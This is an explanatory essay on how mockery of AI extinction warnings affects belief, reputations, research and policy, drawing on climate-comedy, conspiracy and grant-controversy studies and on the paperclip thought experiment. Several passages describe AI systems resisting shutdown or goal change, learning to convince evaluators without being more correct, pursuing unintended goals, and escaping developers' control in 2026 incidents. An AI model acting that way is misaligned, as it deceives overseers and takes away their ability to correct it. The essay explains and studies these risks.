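# How satire and ridicule of AI risk concerns affect policy and the credibility of research

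## What is being ridiculed, and how could ridicule matter?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, including human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Some researchers and officials have warned of it for two decades, and other people have laughed at the warnings for about as long. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) describes a small example. At a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why activists who fear extinction have so little to do with data centre protesters, and the audience laughed.

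### The argument behind the warnings

The argument starts from the growing capability of AI. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) gives the simplest version, which is that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will surpass people. Some researchers expect the final progress to that point to be fast, because a system that is good at AI research could help build a successor that is even better at it. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965, and it is now called an intelligence explosion.

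A very capable system is dangerous only if it aims at the wrong thing, and the next step in the argument is that developers cannot easily prevent this. They train a system on examples and feedback, then look at how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for governments, describes two experiments in which this went wrong. In one, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making more of the answers correct. In the other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent's success in training was consistent with both "get the coin" and "go to that spot", so the researchers could not have determined from it which goal the agent had learned.

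Another concern is loss of control. Some things, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, help a system reach its final goal, whatever that goal is. Philosophers call these instrumental goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the worry that follows from this. When operators notice a mistake and try to shut the system down or change its goal, it may resist, and if it far exceeds them at planning and persuasion by then, they may lose. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves "loss of control" for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It lists three things that would have to coincide: the capability to undermine control, a tendency to use it that way, and a deployment that gives the system the access to do harm. People could also cause a catastrophe without a rogue system,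 for example by using AI to make a biological weapon.

Critics dispute every step. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that Alexander quotes, objects to the picture of intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. On Pinker's view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the best-known reasons to expect AI to resist being switched off. It concludes that a clearer view of the problem may raise difficulties for the traditional case for existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes the last step. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argues that even if we grant a hostile superintelligence, somebody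 still has to explain how it would kill every person, which he says he has never seen anyone do well.

Because so much is in dispute, insiders' personal estimates of the probability of catastrophe, which they call "p(doom)", vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected several: 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, offered 10% to 20% but added that anyone giving such a figure is making a wild guess.

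### The people in the dispute

Philosophers and bloggers worked out much of this before many computer scientists took an interest. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's readers formed the core of the rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander is one of its best-known writers. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort, overlaps with the rationalists and has funded much AI safety work.

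Academic AI researchers are a larger and more divided group. A 2023 survey reached 2,778 of them, and 1,321 answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority gave very high figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because many of the questions came from what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The organisers had invited about 20,000 people, so roughly one in seven replied. If others stayed away for Dietterich's reason, the figures are too high. Opinion may also have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems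 and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

Many of the people who warn about AI work at the companies building it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. CBS News reported his statement to a general audience in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Two months earlier, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing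 automated AI development. These companies also compete fiercely, so Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks a slowdown could be unlikely.

Another group of critics thinks the whole subject draws attention away from harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, both AI researchers, have argued this in the press. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls the extinction thesis an ideological distraction from the concentration of computing power in a few firms. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed this "distraction argument" premise by premise. It depends on the premise that talk of extinction causes hype and investment, and they found no evidence that it does. The success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, would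 explain both the investment and the worry. One of these philosophers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the point about cause and effect for themselves.

AI safety researchers seldom work with researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies present harms. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other.

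### Satire, ridicule, stigma and criticism

Serious criticism gives a reason to reject a particular premise or inference. Satire is comedy that criticises a person, group or idea by exaggerating or imitating it. Ridicule treats a claim or the person who holds it as laughable, with or without an argument. Stigma is a loss of standing that people suffer because of the subject they study or the view they hold. It can last after the jokes that contributed to it have stopped, and it can also develop without any jokes.

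A single text often does several of these things. Marcus mocks "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" and calls Coxon a card-carrying member of the "Doomer" party ("doomer" is a mostly mocking name for someone who thinks AI catastrophe is likely), but the same article defends Coxon against false rumours and sets out the objection about how extinction would actually happen. Other remarks attack the speaker without joking. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts the reasons people give in debates about AI risk, records one speaker who attributed the fear to status anxiety, saying that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around and feel threatened by a cleverer machine. That might be true of some of them, but it would have no bearing on whether the machine is dangerous.

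Some jokes are arguments because their silly conclusion follows from the view they attack. They work as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes a premise by deriving a false conclusion from it. Suppose a more intelligent agent always escapes the control of a less intelligent one. Many government ministers are less intelligent than the scientists they employ, so those scientists should have escaped their ministers' control long ago. They have not, so the premise is false. A satirist could make a sketch out of this and it would still be a sound argument. However, it refutes only the claim that the more intelligent agent always escapes. Someone worried about AI can still argue that an agent with an enormous advantage in speed, planning and persuasion would escape, and the example of the ministers does not refute that.

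An appeal to ridicule presents a view as silly without deriving anything from it. Alexander admitted to Pinker that it would be "viscerally satisfying" to read Pinker's own words aloud on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. That question gives no reason to think any of the sentences are false. Pinker (2026) replied in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by using "Really? Really?" as the heading for a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI releases biological weapons and drones kill the survivors. Pinker then quoted a comic song about nuclear war and remarked that Alexander thinks extinction is more likely than Marco Rubio winning the next Republican presidential nomination. Readers may well find the forecast ridiculous after this, but Pinker's lines don't show which part of it is wrong. Both writers also argued seriously and at length,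 so the mockery is only part of each one's case.

### Four ways ridicule could have an effect

Ridicule can affect research or policy only by changing what people believe or do. It might lead audiences to discount the message, damage speakers' reputations, discourage researchers from studying the subject, or make officials unwilling to be associated with it. All four effects are hard to establish because bad arguments attract jokes and also deserve to be ignored. If people mocked a warning and ignored it, the mockery may not be why they ignored it.

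The best evidence of how ridicule affects audiences would come from a randomized experiment. Researchers would show one group a warning and another group the same warning along with a comedian's treatment of it, then compare what the two groups believe a week later. Random assignment matters because people choose what they watch, so an audience's views can be far from typical before a show begins. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 50.5% on average, three times the researchers' mean. Viewers of a show that mocks AI risk might start out just as far in the other direction.

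Other explanations for disbelief also need to be ruled out. Listeners may find the argument weak or the danger too distant to worry about, or they may suspect a company of advertising its product's power. Wennerberg suggests that safety researchers discuss the death of everyone so calmly that people doubt they mean it. Polls contradict Wennerberg's view that few people outside a small community take the warnings seriously. A majority of Americans see a risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Years of jokes have plainly not prevented public concern, though the polls cannot show how much more there would have been without them.

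Ridicule could also damage the speaker's credibility rather than the message's. Marcus writes that after Coxon resigned, people spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and portrayed him, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative. This was more smear than mockery, but it also targeted the speaker. To show that ridicule lowers a speaker's standing, a researcher would need to find that people trust the same speaker less on the same words after hearing the mockery, or that mocked scientists lose invitations and job offers that similar colleagues keep. Those scientists might instead have lost standing because their forecasts failed or they spoke outside their expertise. Marcus thinks Coxon is a good witness to what AI company staff believe but a poor one on how the world might end. Standing also does not always fall after such attacks. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers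 reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that within days Paul Christiano, a long-established AI safety researcher, and other prominent figures had backed the warning.

Avoidance by researchers is harder to see, because nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write. Useful evidence would include first-hand accounts from scientists who dropped the subject on a supervisor's advice, or a gap between what researchers admit in confidence and what they publish. One large survey gives little sign of such a gap. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. Some may have held back even there, but the simpler reading is that most of them worry more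 about other things. That is consistent with the 2023 survey, since a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. Researchers may also avoid the subject because they cannot easily experiment on systems that do not exist yet, or because more grants are available for other topics. Similarly, stigma could produce the split that Roytburg and Miller measured, but so could differences in training and methods.

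Officials also have reason to fear ridicule. Asteroid researchers long spoke of a "giggle factor", the habit of officials and journalists of laughing at a hazard before weighing it, and at a White House briefing in March 2023 a question about AI killing everyone drew laughter. Evidence that this fear silences officials would be a case of one who worries in private but says nothing in public, ideally with a memo or memoir that gives embarrassment as the reason. A confidential survey can reveal the private worry. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, describes a sizable minority who fear that AI will escape human control. The institute's announcement, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, adds that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe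 at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The sample of 111 people is small, and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey, as Tkeshelashvili (2026) acknowledges in *AI and the Future of National Security*.

Even good evidence that an official worried about AI in private would not show that ridicule kept the official quiet in public. Officials may also keep quiet because industry objects, because a rival country might pull ahead, or because the evidence is thin. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may produce bad policy and waiting may leave society exposed, and a careful official could choose to wait without fearing ridicule. It would be stronger evidence for the effect of ridicule if officials spoke up after the subject had become respectable but the evidence of risk had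 stayed the same. The events of 2026 do not meet that condition, because prominent insiders began to speak out in the same months that AI models escaped their developers' control in several cybersecurity incidents.

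## What do studies of satire and ridicule find?

Researchers have been better able to isolate the effects of ridicule in subjects other than AI. In some experiments, they randomly assigned people to watch comedians talk about climate change, and in others to hear a speaker deride a conspiracy theory. They have also questioned scientists whose grants politicians attacked in Congress. They have run few if any experiments on mockery of AI risk, so applying these results to AI takes some judgement.

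Many of these studies report an effect size called Cohen's *d*. It is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who saw a message score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

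### Comedy about climate change

Much of the research on satire and science concerns American late-night television. In an experiment by the communication researchers Brewer and McKnight, 138 people watched a segment about climate change from John Oliver's *Last Week Tonight*, and 150 watched one about internet regulation. In the climate segment, Oliver complained that news programmes give one sceptic and one scientist equal time, then staged a "statistically representative" debate in which a crowd of scientists in lab coats drowned out three sceptics. Afterwards, the people who saw this segment believed in global warming slightly more than the others did (5.97 against 5.64 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.24). They also rated scientists' belief in it higher (6.21 against 5.63, *d* = 0.44).

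The first of these results is fragile. Brewer and McKnight excluded 15 people from the climate group for misreporting Oliver's opinion, and those people believed in global warming less than the rest of their group did. The comparison group was not screened this way, so the exclusions removed doubters from only one group. When the researchers put the 15 people back, the difference in viewers' own beliefs was no longer statistically significant. The difference in what viewers thought scientists believe remained significant. But Oliver had told viewers that 97% of the papers that took a position blamed humans for warming, so they may simply have learned a fact. The study had no group that heard the same fact without jokes.

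Chris Skurka and colleagues did compare comedy with other styles in *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals* (2018), by showing young adults a frightening, funny or purely informative video about climate change, or an unrelated video. Both the frightening and the funny video made people more willing to take part in activism, but only the frightening one directly raised their sense of the risk. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (2022), Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues ran a preregistered repeat of the experiment with the same videos and a similar sample, and did not find the main effects again. The funny video did raise perceived risk among people under 22, as it had the first time. Brewer and McKnight's participants had a median age of 21, so their results may also apply more to students than to voters or officials.

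Comedy can also divide an audience. For *Kimmel on Climate* (2019), researchers showed young adults one of four edited versions of a monologue by the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel, with the humour, the indignation, both or neither. Leaving out the humour helped narrow the gap between Republicans and Democrats in how risky they thought climate change was. One explanation is that people resist a joke when they or their friends are its target. Skurka, Eng and Oliver (2022), in *On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor*, avoided this problem by using parodies of nature documentaries that didn't mock anyone's politics. In their sample of 1,507 American adults, the parodies raised belief in climate change and perceived risk compared with unrelated videos. Only 23 participants clicked a link the researchers offered for learning more about protecting the environment.

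That fits the broader evidence on humour. Skurka, Eng and Oliver cite a 2018 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of many earlier studies and found that humour has small effects on attitudes and intentions and none on behaviour. Parody was the only style of humour that clearly changed attitudes, with a correlation of 0.22 (equivalent to a *d* of about 0.45).

In *All Joking Aside* (2007), Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne proposed that funny messages persuade weakly because people dismiss them as "just a joke" when forming an opinion on the issue, even though they follow the messages closely, like the person delivering them and argue with them less. If people later forget why they dismissed a message but remember its content, their opinions could shift days after the joke, which psychologists call a sleeper effect. Most of the climate experiments asked their questions straight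 after the video, so they would have missed this effect. By the same reasoning, audiences may also dismiss a comedian's claim that AI is harmless, at least for a while.

*Don't Look Up*, Adam McKay's 2021 Netflix film, is the best-known satire about scientists whom nobody takes seriously. Two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy the Earth, and television presenters and the American president treat them as a joke or a nuisance. McKay meant the comet to stand for climate change. The film's enormous audience chose to watch it, so a survey finding viewers more worried than other people would not show that the film caused the worry.

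*Don't Look Up* and Oliver's segment both side with the scientists and mock the people who ignore them. A comedian who mocks warnings about AI does the opposite. The climate studies show that comedy can sometimes raise concern a little among young viewers, but they do not show that mocking a warning lowers concern by the same amount.

### Mocking a belief

An experiment in Hungary comes closer to that question, because its speakers tried to talk people out of a belief. Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, recruited 813 adults from an internet panel, with a sample designed to match the country's population. Everyone heard a recording of four and a half minutes which claimed that bankers, Jews and the European Union secretly exploit Hungary, and then rated how far they agreed with its claims. The researchers then played each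 person one of four further recordings, chosen at random:

- a rebuttal that used figures and pointed out the theory's logical flaws;
- a speech that went after the same flaws but derided them, and portrayed believers as ridiculous by bringing up people who believe in lizard men;
- an appeal for sympathy with the people the theory accuses, which compared them with the persecuted early Christians;
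- a weather forecast, for comparison.

Orosz and colleagues analysed the 709 people who listened to the end. Belief was lower than in the weather group after the rational reply (*d* = 0.27) and after ridicule (*d* = 0.20), while sympathy made no clear difference. The result for ridicule narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059, against a limit of 0.05). However, when the researchers compared each person's answers before and after the second recording, belief had fallen significantly and by similar amounts after argument (*d* = 0.13) and ridicule (*d* = 0.11), so the results do not show that only argument works. A fall of that size is roughly three points on their scale, which ran from 8 to 88.

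Other ways of weakening conspiracy beliefs do not work much better. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found that exercises that prompt analytical thinking also had small effects. Ridicule had about the effect one would expect from any short message. But Orosz and colleagues measured only the immediate effect, and their mocking speech also contained arguments, since it attacked the same logical flaws as the rational one, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the ridicule added.

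*‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study of people who had left conspiracy communities, suggests by contrast that mockery is ineffective for debunking and may make believers defensive. The two findings can both be true, because the Hungarian sample came from the general public, while this study looked at people who had been deeply involved in those communities. If ridicule of AI risk concerns works similarly, it would be more likely to put off somebody who has just heard of the idea than to change the mind of somebody who has worried about it for years.

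Orosz and colleagues think that ridicule works because listeners do not want to belong to a group that looks foolish. A listener who rejects a belief in lizard men for this reason could also drop a well-supported belief, if a speaker made its holders look silly enough. A rational rebuttal should work less well against a true belief than against a false one, because the speaker has fewer real flaws to point out.

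### What satire does to the person it targets

The evidence about reputations is stronger. In research published in 2025, the psychologist Hooria Jazaieri and the marketing professor Derek Rucker studied whether humour softens criticism or makes it worse. *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025), from Kellogg Insight, a publication of Rucker's business school, describes most of the experiments.

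*Satire “sharpens the blade” of criticism* (Young, 2025) reports a study that began with 40 YouTube videos about 20 famous men. Each man appeared in one satirical and one directly critical video on the same topic. For the American football player Tom Brady, whose team faced accusations of deflating footballs to gain an advantage, these were a comedy sketch and a press conference. The 1,311 participants each watched one video and rated the man's reputation from 1 to 7. Participants found the two kinds of video equally critical, but those who had watched satire rated the men's reputations slightly lower.

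A sketch and a press conference differ in many ways besides the humour, so something else may explain the result of this comparison. Jazaieri and Rucker then showed nearly 300 people the same photograph of the football manager José Mourinho, either alone, with a headline criticising his record of losing jobs, or with a satirical headline about it. His reputation was lowest with the satirical headline. They found the same pattern with an invented person, so the effect does not require a celebrity whom people already enjoy laughing at.

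They argue that satire does more damage than direct criticism because it makes its target seem less human. In one experiment, 185 people rated Mourinho's capacity to act with intention, think at a high level and feel emotions. Ratings were lower after the satirical headline than after the critical one. Jazaieri told the broadcaster DW that satire distorts a person into a caricature, whereas ordinary criticism addresses particular actions or statements. A further test supported this explanation. The researchers showed 477 people either a satirical or a critical video about Kevin Burns, the former head of the e-cigarette company Juul, then asked some to imagine a pleasant, relaxed meeting with him and others to imagine an outdoor scene. Satire did more damage than criticism among those who imagined the outdoor scene, but not among those who imagined meeting Burns.

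This is the best experimental support for the idea that ridicule harms the people who give a warning. A researcher may lose more standing when a comedian caricatures them than when a critic seriously attacks them on the same point. But the participants rated reputations soon after the jokes, which were mostly about conduct, such as cheating or losing a job. Jazaieri and Rucker did not test whether the jokes made people less likely to believe the target on a question of fact, and someone could think less of a scientist but still accept their figures. Earlier studies of political comedy also had mixed results. Kellogg Insight mentions one in which Tina Fey's impersonation of Sarah Palin lowered approval of Palin, and another in which viewers of political comedy thought better of Congress than viewers of ordinary news did.

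Jazaieri and Rucker raise the problem that targets of satire may find it hard to defend themselves. A serious reply to a joke can look humourless, and joking back has its own drawbacks. In *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness* (Yeo, Freiling and colleagues, 2025), 723 people heard an audio clip in which a scientist talked about renewable energy with gentle satire, harsh satire or none. Those who heard satire found the scientist more aggressive, and people who found the scientist more aggressive tended to trust the scientist less. Comedians do not depend on the audience's trust as scientists do, so they have less to lose in such an exchange.

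### Scientists whose grants politicians attacked

Researchers cannot ethically damage scientists' careers to see whether they change subject, but a political dispute in the United States created similar conditions. In July 2003 the Republican congressman Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. Four of them were for studies of sexual behaviour. Toomey called the studies much less worthy of public money than work on devastating diseases, and asked "who thinks up this stuff?" His amendment failed by two votes. That October a congressional staff member accidentally sent the NIH a far longer list of questioned grants, which a conservative Christian lobby group later said it had written. The NIH reviewed every grant on the list, found them all scientifically sound and withdrew no money.

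The sociologist Joanna Kempner studied how the episode affected the researchers. For *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008), she interviewed 30 of them and then sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied. Of those, 51% said they now removed "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of grant applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." Seventeen per cent dropped a study or decided not to renew it, and 7% redesigned their work to look less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences. Because of the controversy, two people moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research.

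About 10% of the researchers said the attack had strengthened their commitment to finish and publicise their work, and several called their place on the list a "badge of honor". Even these people censored themselves in their applications. Most of the group kept applying to the NIH because only federal grants could pay for large projects, and all but eight of the 82 had already submitted another proposal. They believed they could still get funding if they described their work carefully.

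Kempner says that the study cannot show that the controversy caused these changes. The researchers were recalling events from two or three years earlier, and they had won and lost other grants since. She had no comparison group of scientists who worked on similar topics but had not drawn attention. The people who replied may also have been unusual. Three of those she approached refused because they feared the data would be subpoenaed, while eight were eager to take part. Still, researchers' accounts of dropping a specific study because of a specific event are better evidence than a general impression that a field has grown timid.

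It is harder to say how much of this was a reaction to ridicule. Toomey's question was mocking, but he asked it while trying to take away the researchers' funding, and his allies objected to the studies on moral grounds. Over half of the respondents thought the political climate had made the NIH less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour. A scientist who didn't mind being mocked could still drop a topic for that reason.

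The rewording also makes avoidance hard to measure. Kempner could not count grants on sexual behaviour with a keyword search, because the researchers had deleted the keywords. Counting papers that mention "existential risk" would present the same problem, since a low count could mean that researchers avoid the subject or that they study it under a more respectable name.

### The Golden Fleece and the search for alien signals

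Political mockery of science was a regular event in Washington long before Toomey. From 1975 to 1988 Senator William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, gave a monthly "Golden Fleece Award" to public spending he considered wasteful. In 1978 he gave it to NASA for its plans to search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) by listening for radio signals from other civilisations. In 1981 he persuaded Congress to remove the programme's funding for the following year. The astronomer Carl Sagan then visited him to argue for the search, after which Proxmire dropped his opposition and the funding resumed.

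NASA began its main search for extraterrestrial intelligence, the High Resolution Microwave Survey, in October 1992. Less than a year later, in September 1993, the Senate passed an amendment by Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada to end it. Bryan said he hoped this would be the end of "Martian hunting season at the taxpayer's expense" and complained that the programme had yet to catch a single little green fellow. Private donors later paid for part of the search to continue.

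Because the jokes are so memorable, it is easy to give them too much of the blame. The federal deficit was a leading political issue that year, and Congress was looking for savings everywhere. In June, NASA's space station survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote. In October, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas on which the government had already spent about two billion dollars, so a project could lose its funding without being ridiculed. *Searching for Good Science* (1999), by the NASA historian Stephen Garber, attributes the SETI decision to a combination of worry about the deficit, weak support from other scientists and from aerospace contractors, bad timing, and the programme's undeserved association with flying saucers and the like.

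Budget pressure is also only part of the explanation. The search cost about 12 million dollars a year, less than a thousandth of NASA's budget, so ending it did almost nothing to reduce the deficit. Members of Congress who wanted to be seen cutting waste could choose among many small programmes, and this one was easy to laugh at and had few defenders with jobs or contracts at stake. Most plausibly, the deficit created the demand for cuts and ridicule helped make this programme a target. If so, mockery is most dangerous to a research programme when money is short and the programme has no powerful supporters. A well-funded field with industrial backing could survive far more of it.

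Senator William Proxmire could still be persuaded after he had publicly mocked the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and cut its funding. He gave way after Carl Sagan explained the search to him. Sagan was already respected and famous, though, and a less well-known astronomer might not have got the meeting.

### Applying the findings to AI risk

Damage to a speaker's reputation has the firmest support of the four ways ridicule might matter, because Jazaieri and Rucker found it in repeated experiments with random assignment and different targets. For AI risk, evidence is still missing on whether people who think less of a researcher after a joke also give less weight to the researcher's warning.

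The evidence that ridicule leads audiences to discount the warning itself is weaker. Short pieces of comedy or ridicule usually shift opinion slightly, and the climate replication shows that even these shifts can fail to replicate. But the experiments tested a single exposure, while a person who follows the news hears many jokes about AI over several years. We can't determine from these experiments whether the effects of repeated jokes add up or people stop noticing them.

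Kempner's survey makes it believable that mockery leads researchers to avoid a subject when it comes with a threat to their funding. Not everyone who works on AI risk faces that threat. A researcher paid by an AI company or a sympathetic donor has less to fear from a senator's joke than one who depends on federal grants, as nearly all of Kempner's researchers did. A young academic without such backing would be more like the researchers Kempner surveyed.

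The evidence is thinnest on officials who avoid a subject for fear of embarrassment. In the SETI case, the politicians told the jokes and suffered no visible harm for it, whereas an official who wants to support an unusual programme risks becoming the target. Bryan's success suggests that anyone who defended the search faced that risk, but the vote alone does not show how many senators opposed the search on its merits, how many wanted to save money and how many just wanted to avoid ridicule.

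## How did paperclips and Roko's basilisk come to stand for AI risk?

Many of the jokes about AI risk draw on two thought experiments. One is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys the world to make paperclips. The other is Roko's basilisk, an imaginary future AI that tortures people who did not help to create it. AI safety researchers still use the paperclip maximiser to explain what worries them. Few of them have defended the basilisk, and the man who proposed it meant it as a reason not to build a certain kind of AI.

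### Bostrom's paperclips

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) considers what a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, might be like. Paperclips first appear among his reasons not to assume that such a system would resemble a person. It could have the goal of serving humanity and no desire to rebel, or its only goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. They appear again when he describes well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing the system's goals, and the system turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

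The paperclip example combines two claims. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. A doctor and a poisoner may know the same chemistry but want to use it for different things. The second is that almost any goal leads to instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help achieve the original one. A system needs metal and energy to make paperclips, and people need these too. It will also make fewer paperclips if it lets its operators switch it off.

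Bostrom also argues that the system would not choose to give up its goal. An agent whose top goal is X judges every option, including changing that goal, by how much X it leads to. Turning itself into an agent that wants Y would lead to less X, so it has a reason to refuse. He limits this argument to systems with a single, clearly defined top goal, which people may not have.

The thought experiment does not depend on paperclips. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes an AI that converts all available matter into computer processors to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Another AI, built to increase the number of smiles, rearranges human faces.

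Bostrom did not predict that anyone would build a paperclip maximiser, and he gave no probability for it. He used the same argument about goals to reach the hopeful conclusion that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would stay friendly. He ended the paper by recommending that people develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons.

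Critics can fairly object that the paperclip example describes current systems poorly, because developers do not write a single goal into a modern chatbot. The agent that learned to go to the coin's old spot better shows how a trained system can end up with a goal nobody intended. But that agent was harmless, and part of the dispute is whether a far more capable one would pursue such a goal ruthlessly.

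### From argument to punchline

In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game in which the player plays the AI. The player starts by clicking a button to make paperclips one at a time, then sells them to buy machines that make more, and adds computing power. Eventually the player takes control of the Earth and sends out probes that copy themselves, until all the matter in the universe has become paperclips. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* describes having to retrain oneself early on to maximise paperclips rather than wealth. Players wipe out humanity to make a number go up, without wishing anybody harm, which is close to Bostrom's point.

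Journalists have used the paperclip example both to explain the worry about AI and to laugh at it. IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) explains that an AI need not be evil to destroy everyone. Innovation Toronto's *Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control* calls the scenario "apparently silly" but explains that Bostrom intended a serious point. By contrast, Elledge (2026), in *What the rich and powerful are really saying about AI*, jokingly promises that AI will "turn us all into paperclips" and that wages and water will become things of the past. The joke repeats Bostrom's conclusion without his reasoning, so a reader who meets the idea this way could easily mistake it for a literal prediction about paperclips.

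Pictures of fictional robots give a different wrong impression by suggesting that the danger comes from robots that hate people, whereas a paperclip maximiser needs no feelings about people at all. *The Terminator* (1984) gave picture editors a metal skeleton with glowing red eyes, and Skynet, the film's military AI, became a common shorthand for machines turning on their makers. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), a column about extinction warnings, ran under a 1967 photograph of the Cybermen from *Doctor Who* building a weapon on the moon. The *Terminator* films are closer to the theory in one respect, because Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off. There is little direct evidence on whether such pictures make readers take a warning less seriously. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people the same article with different illustrations.

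### Are corporations the real paperclip maximisers?

In December 2017 two science fiction writers used the paperclip example to criticize the technology industry. One was Ted Chiang, whose *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) started from Elon Musk's version, in which an AI that picks strawberries covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang observed that most people find this absurd, and suggested that technologists take it seriously because they are used to companies that behave that way. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quoted his line that technologists had created "a devil in their own image".

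Charlie Stross made a similar case that month in a talk in Leipzig, which he published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). As Boing Boing (2017) summarised it, Stross thinks corporations are "slow AIs" that put growth above any moral consideration, and that the billionaires who run them project their fear of their own companies onto computers. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* took up the idea and argued that financial software is most dangerous when it works properly, because it then maximises only short-term shareholder value. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025) still makes the comparison, and says that expecting a company to act ethically is like expecting a paperclip maximiser to stop before it has used up the planet.

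Chiang and Stross try to explain why rich technologists believe AI is dangerous, but the belief could still be true. If anything, their comparison of companies to AI supports part of it. It is easier to believe that a machine without a conscience could pursue its goal at everybody else's expense if companies do so for profit even though they employ people with consciences. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander replied that Chiang's comparison was a good point, but that capitalism is one example of something more general, since evolution optimises for reproduction and politics for winning elections.

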